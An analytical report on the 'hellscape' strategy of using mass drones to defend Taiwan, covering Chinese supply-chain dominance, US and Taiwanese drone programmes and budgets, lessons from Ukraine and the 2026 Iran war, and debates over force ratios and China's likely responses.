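Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones. Common estimates of their share range from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the market and on whether the share is of units or sales. China also makes most of the world's lithium batteries and about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors. According to ISW, it controls around 60 per cent of the supply of germanium, which is used in thermal cameras.

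China's commercial drone industry would help it most in a long war, after both sides had used up their initial stocks. A factory that makes camera drones can't quickly switch to making weapons that can cross the Strait, but companies that make motors, batteries and flight controllers could supply parts for both. Chinese troops landing in Taiwan could use even small commercial drones to scout or to drop explosives on defenders.

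Taiwan could not count on replacing the drones it lost. Its factories would be under missile attack, and a blockade would keep out both parts and finished drones. Its prewar stockpile would therefore matter more than its production rate. The United States could keep its factories running but would still have to carry the drones across the Pacific.

AI could widen China's lead in manufacturing. Staheli (2026), a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told the April hearing that cheap, open Chinese models make it easier to put AI into factories and low-cost robots. Those deployments can supply data for improving AI. This would matter mainly for long-term industrial competition and would probably have little effect on a war in the next few years.

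China can also withhold parts and materials. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, a large American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. ISW, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese customs was limiting or delaying shipments of germanium, quartz and magnets to Taiwan in August 2026. Makers of chip equipment were already facing delays of several months.

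American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with critical Chinese components, and Taiwan's military also avoids them for fear of sabotage or spying. Drone makers in both places must therefore pay more for parts from elsewhere or make the parts themselves on a smaller scale. But an analyst quoted in C4ISRNet's *The US usually sells weapons to Taiwan* (2026) said the biggest appeal of Taiwanese drones was that their supply chain excluded China. Export orders could pay for larger factories, though the exported drones would not be in Taiwan if a war began.

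### Replicator and its successors

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Pentagon sought about $500 million a year for the programme but had delivered only hundreds of systems by the deadline.

There were problems besides money. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies, and the RAND swarm would depend on such software.

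The Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under its special operations command. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, plans to buy 200,000 drones by 2027 with a budget of about $1 billion, or some $5,000 each. The first round, in early 2026, offered about $150 million in orders for 30,000 small attack drones. If companies deliver them, the programme will supply far more drones than Replicator did. But their range is short, so in the Strait they could help only in the last few kilometres before the beach, and only if they were already on Taiwan.

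LUCAS, a drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed that costs about $35,000, is the closest American match to the long-range drone in the CNAS plan. The US military sent a squadron of them to the Middle East in December 2025, so at least one cheap long-range design has gone beyond testing. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, judges that most of the American systems meant for a hellscape are still experimental.

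### The manufacturers' argument

The companies that make these weapons think large numbers of them could prevent the war. The best known is Anduril, a Californian company founded in 2017. In a 2025 TED talk, its founder, Palmer Luckey, described a hypothetical Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces quickly run out of weapons. He argued that the United States has too few missiles and that they are too complicated to replace quickly. Simpler weapons, he said, could be built on ordinary production lines, and autonomy would let a few people control many of them. In his view, China's leaders would not attack if they could see that such an arsenal would outlast their invasion fleet.

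Luckey is right about the shortage. In the CSIS wargame, American players used up their LRASM anti-ship missiles within a week. But Anduril sells the proposed solution, so its claims about price and performance need checking against what it has delivered.

In June 2024 the US government approved the sale to Taiwan of up to 291 of Anduril's Altius 600M attack drones for an estimated $300 million. That is about $1 million each, including launchers, training and support. The first batch arrived in August 2025, which is quick for an American arms sale to Taiwan. At that price, Taiwan's six-year drone budget would buy about 7,300, well short of the tens of thousands in the CNAS plan.

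Reliability is also in doubt. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software shut down during a US Navy exercise off California. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of rapid testing. That is reasonable for a company developing new weapons, but weapons still in testing are unlikely to deter anyone. Easton found the PLA's public reaction to the hellscape plan mostly scornful. Chinese officers might be more worried in private, but larger deliveries would give them more reason to worry than the plan does.

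### Taiwan's drone budget

Taiwan has been making about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. Its government wants the industry to make 180,000 a year by 2028, roughly 20 times as many. Companies are unlikely to build factories on that scale without firm orders, and for most of 2026 Taiwan's politicians could not agree on any.

In November 2025 President William Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion over eight years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The plan included about 208,000 attack drones and 1,320 attack boats. Taiwan's industry would need about 21 years to build the drones at 10,000 a year, even if it made nothing else, or 14 months at the rate targeted for 2028. The opposition parties, which hold a majority in the legislature, were still blocking the budget in March 2026, according to the advocacy group FAPA (2026).

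In May the legislature passed a smaller version that paid for American weapons but left out the domestic systems, including the drones and a new missile interceptor. In July an American diplomat was urging Taiwan to build a "hornet's nest" of drones (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict*).

On 27 August the legislature passed an opposition bill with a planned NT$240 billion (about $7.5 billion) for drones over six years, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. The money would both buy drones and develop Taiwan's drone industry. Spending all of it on the 208,000 planned drones would allow about $36,000 for each, close to the price of a LUCAS, but would leave nothing for the boats, new factories or spare parts. Taiwan can therefore afford the planned number only if many of the drones are small and cheap, and those could not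 reach the outer layers of the hellscape.

The law also doesn't guarantee funding. It caps annual spending and requires a yearly review, and the money must come from Taiwan's regular budgets. ISW points out that the legislature passed the 2026 budget only on 14 August, after a delay of nearly a year. A similar delay could mean that drones are already obsolete when Taiwan buys them. The cabinet reportedly decided to support the law and was preparing to add the first funds to the 2027 budget.

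American weapons may not fill the gap soon. Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un "paisaje infernal" en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, reports that President Trump had delayed approval of a $14 billion arms package before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and that Taiwanese officials feared the war with Iran would hold up earlier orders. It also describes two prototype underwater drones, shaped like torpedoes, that the Taiwanese company AwareOcean has built for the navy. They can reportedly identify targets and attack alone or in a swarm.

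Taiwan's forces are already using drones in simpler ways. In live-fire drills on 27 August, drones found targets and sent their positions to artillery crews. ISW thinks this would probably not be enough to stop a PLA advance, partly because Chinese missiles could destroy the guns. It recommends adding large numbers of cheap attack drones.

### Taiwan's slow adoption of AI

Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces have barely begun to use AI. In *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, Chao and Bresnick (2026) found nearly 50 articles on AI published since 2023 by Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank. Only about a third discussed Taiwan's own problems with the technology. The same publications carried almost 90 articles on drones and other uncrewed systems.

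According to those articles, each service develops AI to its own standards. The military has too little computing capacity and too little good data, and its units often don't share the data they have. It has few AI specialists, and its ties to private companies are weak, partly because of fears of espionage. Those fears have also led it to keep many networks disconnected from the outside, which protects them from Chinese hackers but makes it harder to update AI software and supply it with data. The armed forces also struggle to recruit, and have filled only about 80 per cent of their posts.

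The defence ministry has responded since 2024 by setting up an innovation office and an AI office. The AI office is focusing on uses such as image recognition and cyber defence. Chao and Bresnick want it to set common standards for all the services. They also want AI spending included in the regular defence budget so that it doesn't depend on special bills like the one in May.

These weaknesses would harm a joint defence with the United States more than they would harm the CNAS plan, whose long-range drones would carry their own radar seekers. Taiwan could buy those seekers ready-made, though it would still have to test them. Passing targets quickly between Taiwanese and American forces is much harder because it requires compatible software, shared data and enough trust to connect the networks. Taiwan is not a US treaty ally, and Chinese intelligence has repeatedly penetrated Taiwan's military,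 so Washington has reasons to limit what it shares even if Taiwan solves the technical problems.

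## What recent drone wars show about a fight in the Taiwan Strait

Purchases and production figures show what each side could bring to a war, but not how well its drones would work against an enemy trying to stop them. The best evidence of that comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, and the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. The weaker side relied heavily on cheap drones in both wars, but neither war tested drones against a large invasion fleet.

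### Ukraine

On land, drones have made attacking slow and costly. Surveillance drones spot troops as they gather, and artillery or attack drones hit them before they reach their objective. According to Davis (2025) in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, one operator can send six drones in turn at an approaching tank before it gets close enough to fire back. Such drones reportedly account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. It takes 130 of them to cost about as much as one American Javelin antitank missile. Davis calculates that even if nine in ten drones missed, they would score 13 times as many hits for the same money as Javelins that never missed.

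Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships and, together with anti-ship missiles, have kept the Russian navy from controlling parts of the Black Sea. This is the closest precedent for the Strait, because it shows that a cheap boat carrying enough explosive can destroy a warship. But Ukraine has not had to stop a large fleet crossing under fighter cover.

AI has played a modest part in recent drone wars. Davis found that most drones sent their video to a ground station for software to analyse, because a powerful AI chip would drain a small drone's spare battery in about ten seconds. Jamming cuts that link. Pixel lock avoids the problem because it only has to track a target the operator has already chosen. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe the Ukrainian versions as simple, cheap and effective. This is good evidence that terminal guidance would work in the last few kilometres before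 a beach, but not that a drone could find a ship by itself 80 km out.

Ukraine has also shown how many drones a country can make during a war. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its output at roughly 4.5 million in 2025, although they also give a monthly figure of 200,000, which would come to only 2.4 million a year. Even the lower figure is at least 240 times what Taiwan makes. Much of Ukraine's output consists of short-range drones that would be useless in the middle of the Strait.

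### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack by firing at Gulf states and the American bases in them. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* found that drones made up about 71 per cent of the strikes from 1 to 8 March 2026. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. Most of the drones were Shaheds, and they mainly disrupted infrastructure and made the defenders use up costly interceptors.

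A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make and a Patriot interceptor $3 million to $4 million, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky?* (2026). The United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 most advanced Patriot interceptors against Iran, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). At $3.9 million each, those interceptors cost between $4.1 billion and $5.6 billion. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Patriot stocks fell below 1,000 after fighting resumed. Drones were only part of the reason, since Patriots are also one of the few defences against ballistic missiles.

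Ukraine shoots down drones more cheaply with interceptor drones, which typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. Ukrainian officials say that the country made over 100,000 of them in 2025 and that they succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, shooting down one Shahed would take fewer than two interceptors on average and cost less than $7,000, so the defender would spend less than the attacker. Chinese escorts could carry interceptor drones too, so the cost advantage that the hellscape plan depends on may shrink as navies adapt.

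Cost is also an incomplete measure of success. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, told Breaking Defense that what matters is "achieving operational success" (*Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’*, 2026). Iran's drones did poorly by that standard. Some got through and did extensive damage to bases, but Park judges that they did not reduce American and allied operations. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month, a figure Boot cites in *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons*.

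A Chinese captain would likewise fire an expensive missile to save a landing ship full of troops. The drones would be most effective if the escorts ran out of missiles during a crossing, but the escorts would be only hours from ports where they might reload.

Taiwan would face the same problem if China attacked with drones. Its Tien Kung interceptors cost about $1 million to $1.5 million each, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cheap drones, costly defenses*, in which a Taiwanese defence researcher recommends mobile anti-aircraft guns instead. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* explains that American bases in Japan and Guam are also highly vulnerable to Chinese drones and missiles, and that replacing the Patriots used against Iran will take years.

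### Three to one, or twenty to one

American planners long held that an attacker needs three times the defender's firepower to be sure of winning. The recent drone wars have led them to think the figure is closer to 20 or even 30 times, The Economist reported in September 2026, in an article that Infobae translated. *美台密推「地獄景象」戰略！《經濟學人》揭中國犯台恐需20倍火力* (周, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the article, attributes the estimate to only some American strategists and mentions no calculation behind it.

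The old rule at least has a model that people can examine. Davis traces it to Frederick Lanchester, who modelled the gun battles of the First World War. In Lanchester's equations, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. As a result, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to the quality of its weapons, so an army twice as large is four times as strong.

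If the planners' ratio refers to numbers, then under the model drones would have to have multiplied each defender's advantage by between 44 and 100. An attacker with three times as many units only breaks even if each defending unit is nine times as effective as an attacking one. At 20 to one, each defending unit must be 400 times as effective, and at 30 to one, 900 times. Davis's most favourable comparison, of drones with Javelins, gives a factor of 13 for the same money, and in Ukraine both armies have drones.

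Lanchester's equations also fit drones badly, because drones arrive in salvos and the other side can shoot them down. Davis prefers a model by Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, in which a salvo does damage only if it exceeds what the target's defences can stop. If a group of ships can shoot down 80 drones at once, a salvo of 120 accurate drones scores 40 hits and a salvo of 80 scores none. A weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one in this model if it finds the enemy first and fires enough. The model gives no fixed ratio, and the advantage goes to whichever side fires effectively first, which in a war over Taiwan would probably be China.

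Davis doubts that drones inherently favour defenders. Troops have to gather in large numbers both to take ground and to hold it, which exposes them to drone attack. If the PLA got ashore, Taiwanese units massing to drive it back would face the same danger.

Ukraine's experience supports the planners' general point that attacking has become harder, but not a particular number. A ratio of firepower is also a poor guide to an invasion that depends on landing ships, because 20 times as many missiles would not carry any more troops across the Strait.

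### From Ukraine to the Strait

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis, was one of the first detailed attempts to apply the lessons of drone wars to Taiwan. They studied the fighting around Tripoli in 2019 and 2020, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and the first 19 months of the war in Ukraine, then ran a tabletop exercise on an invasion of Taiwan. They concluded that drones were changing war gradually and worked best alongside artillery and missiles. They also judged that if China invaded at that time, it would be better placed to use drones than either the United States or Taiwan.

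Distance was a large part of the reason, because long-range drones cost more than most of those used in Ukraine. The United States would have to put small drones on Taiwan before a war to have them there in time, because delivering them once the war had started would tie up scarce transport and risk losing it. The CNAS team suggested doing so but acknowledged that it would be politically risky.

Open water helps the defenders because a fleet has no trees or buildings to hide behind and each transport carries many more soldiers than a tank. But warships have radars, guns and missiles that tanks lack, and rough seas make small boats and cameras less reliable.

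Jamming would probably also be worse in the Taiwan Strait than in Ukraine. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons for places where communication is impossible. Ukraine's success with drones flown by human pilots is only partial evidence of how well such weapons would work.

Taiwan would also have to fight mostly with the weapons and parts it already had, whereas Ukraine has received them overland throughout the war. The United States has yet to deliver about $32 billion of arms that Taiwan has ordered. A Taiwanese engineering professor who co-leads a government panel on drones estimated that a high-intensity war could require 4 million drones and 10,000 uncrewed vessels, according to 蕃新聞's *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口 無人機塞滿台海能讓習近平不敢開戰？* (2026). The drone figure is about 19 times the number Taiwan plans to buy.

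China also has plenty of drones. Ukraine has repeatedly been first to use drones in new ways, but the CNAS team found that Russia adapted quickly and increased production in a way Ukraine could not match. China's drone industry is far larger than Russia's. Ditter expects that China could launch swarms against ships from land, the air or other ships, so American vessels coming to help Taiwan would face the same kind of attack as the invasion fleet.

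Pettyjohn and Campbell changed their advice between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 they wrote mainly about what American forces should buy, and urged Taiwan to connect its drones to artillery units with shared software. In 2026 they gave Taiwan the main part, and criticised its forces for using drones mostly to find targets for other weapons instead of attacking ships directly. They were also more hopeful than in 2024, when they had stressed that drones alone would not win the war, and now argued that drones combined with mines and missiles could defeat the landing.

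The change was partly political. The Trump administration wanted Taiwan to do more for its own defence, and Pettyjohn and Campbell presented the plan as a way to satisfy that demand. The new version solves the problem of distance, since the drones would already be on the island, but it does not address China's lead in production.

### Finding and hiding

Some scholars think enthusiasts exaggerate how much drones have changed warfare. The political scientist Antonio Calcara and co-authors argued in 2022 that drones had not ended the old contest between finding and hiding, in which better sensors lead to better concealment and air defences. They called claims of a revolution "at least premature and probably exaggerated" (quoted by CNAS). A counterargument is that drones have since become much cheaper and more numerous, so an army can afford to lose most of them. But hiding still works in Ukraine,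 where drone operators survive by working from trenches and buildings.

In the Strait, AI might help China most, since Taiwan's truck-mounted launchers are harder to find than China's ships. In August 2026 the PLA's newspaper predicted that AI-enabled swarms would make the battlefield completely transparent and allow extremely rapid strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026). If that happened, Taiwan could no longer count on hiding its launchers.

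Davis doubts that any battlefield will become transparent, because weather, jamming and deception still hide things. Iran's experience offers him some support. After launching 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March, Iran still launched between 190 and 392 a day for the next week while under heavy air attack. Bondar reads the drop as a planned shift from an opening shock to a steadier campaign, though the loss of launchers may also explain part of it. However, Iran is more than 40 times the size of Taiwan and has many more places to hide a launcher.

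### Taiwan's willingness

Wes Hutto, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, considers the plan clever but thinks Taiwan won't adopt it. Armed forces buy fighters and warships partly to show that they belong to a sovereign state, and Hutto argues that this matters especially to Taiwan because so few countries recognise it. In 2019 Taiwan moved to buy 66 F-16s for $8.1 billion. The same money would buy about 230,000 attack drones at $35,000 each, roughly the price of an American LUCAS.

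Hutto also doubts that the public would accept the plan. Taiwan's main parties disagree about how serious the Chinese threat is. Many people remember living under martial law, and preparing the whole island for a siege could again give the army a dangerous amount of power. Ukraine is an unattractive model because its defence has led to years of destructive war. In survey research that Hutto cites, people with little confidence in Taiwan's military were less willing to fight, especially if they didn't expect American troops to come. A plan that assumes those troops won't come might therefore make people less willing to carry it out.

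The drone law of August 2026 is a partial answer, because it suggests the parties can agree on drones even while they disagree about China. Taiwan can also add drones without giving up its fighters. But 蕃新聞 reported that some officers fear drones will take money from Patriot missiles, aircraft and ships, and the law doesn't settle that argument. Hutto concludes that Taiwan still needs a firm American commitment. If that is right, Taiwan is least likely to build a hellscape in the case Pettyjohn and Campbell designed it for, a war without American help.

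### Ships, missiles and American resolve

Others think that geography and conventional forces matter more than drones. According to War on the Rocks, Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, has argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Shugart (2026) responds in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* that China has spent years working to overcome these obstacles. It has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, developed equipment for landing forces without a port, and hardened dozens of air bases. None of this depends on AI, and neither do the American submarines that heavily damaged Chinese fleets in CSIS wargames.

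Supporters of hellscape mostly accept that drones can't replace ships and missiles. The American version also depends on a president willing to carry it out. On a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump questioned whether it made sense to fight so far from the United States. According to Infobae's translation, commanders are continuing with the plan partly because they think China is unlikely to attack before the end of the decade, when someone else will be president.

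Analysts disagree about whether the war with Iran has weakened deterrence. CSIS doubts that depleted missile stocks will deter China, but Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* argues that shortages are highly unlikely to lead to a great-power war. More drones would ease the shortage of anti-ship weapons but not of interceptors for ballistic missiles.

### How China might respond

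China's official reaction to hellscape has been contemptuous. A defence ministry spokesman said that its American advocates "should prepare to burn in hell", and the PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger". But Easton found that many Chinese military experts take the idea seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as a key to future war. Some also see the plan as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and force it to spend money on countermeasures. The experts' doubts are mainly about whether the United States can make the plan work.

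These experts suggest several responses, including putting laser weapons on ships and improving intelligence and electronic warfare. Lasers don't depend on a limited supply of missiles, so they would weaken the drones' main advantage against escorts, but they have to stay on each target for a time and work less well in fog or rain. Jamming would be less effective against drones with their own seekers.

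Chinese experts also propose attacking American supply lines. Such attacks would seriously threaten the American version of hellscape, which needs ships and aircraft to bring drones across the Pacific. They would matter less to a stockpile already hidden on Taiwan, although the PLA would also be bombing the island's depots and roads.

An unnamed Taiwanese security official cited by Taipei Times (2026) has claimed that the PLA is even more worried than Easton's sources suggest. The official pointed to intelligence that a PLA assessment gave China "no chance of victory" if Taiwan put the hellscape strategy into practice. Taiwan's government has an interest in publicising such a finding, and Taiwan has not yet built the force that the assessment concerns.
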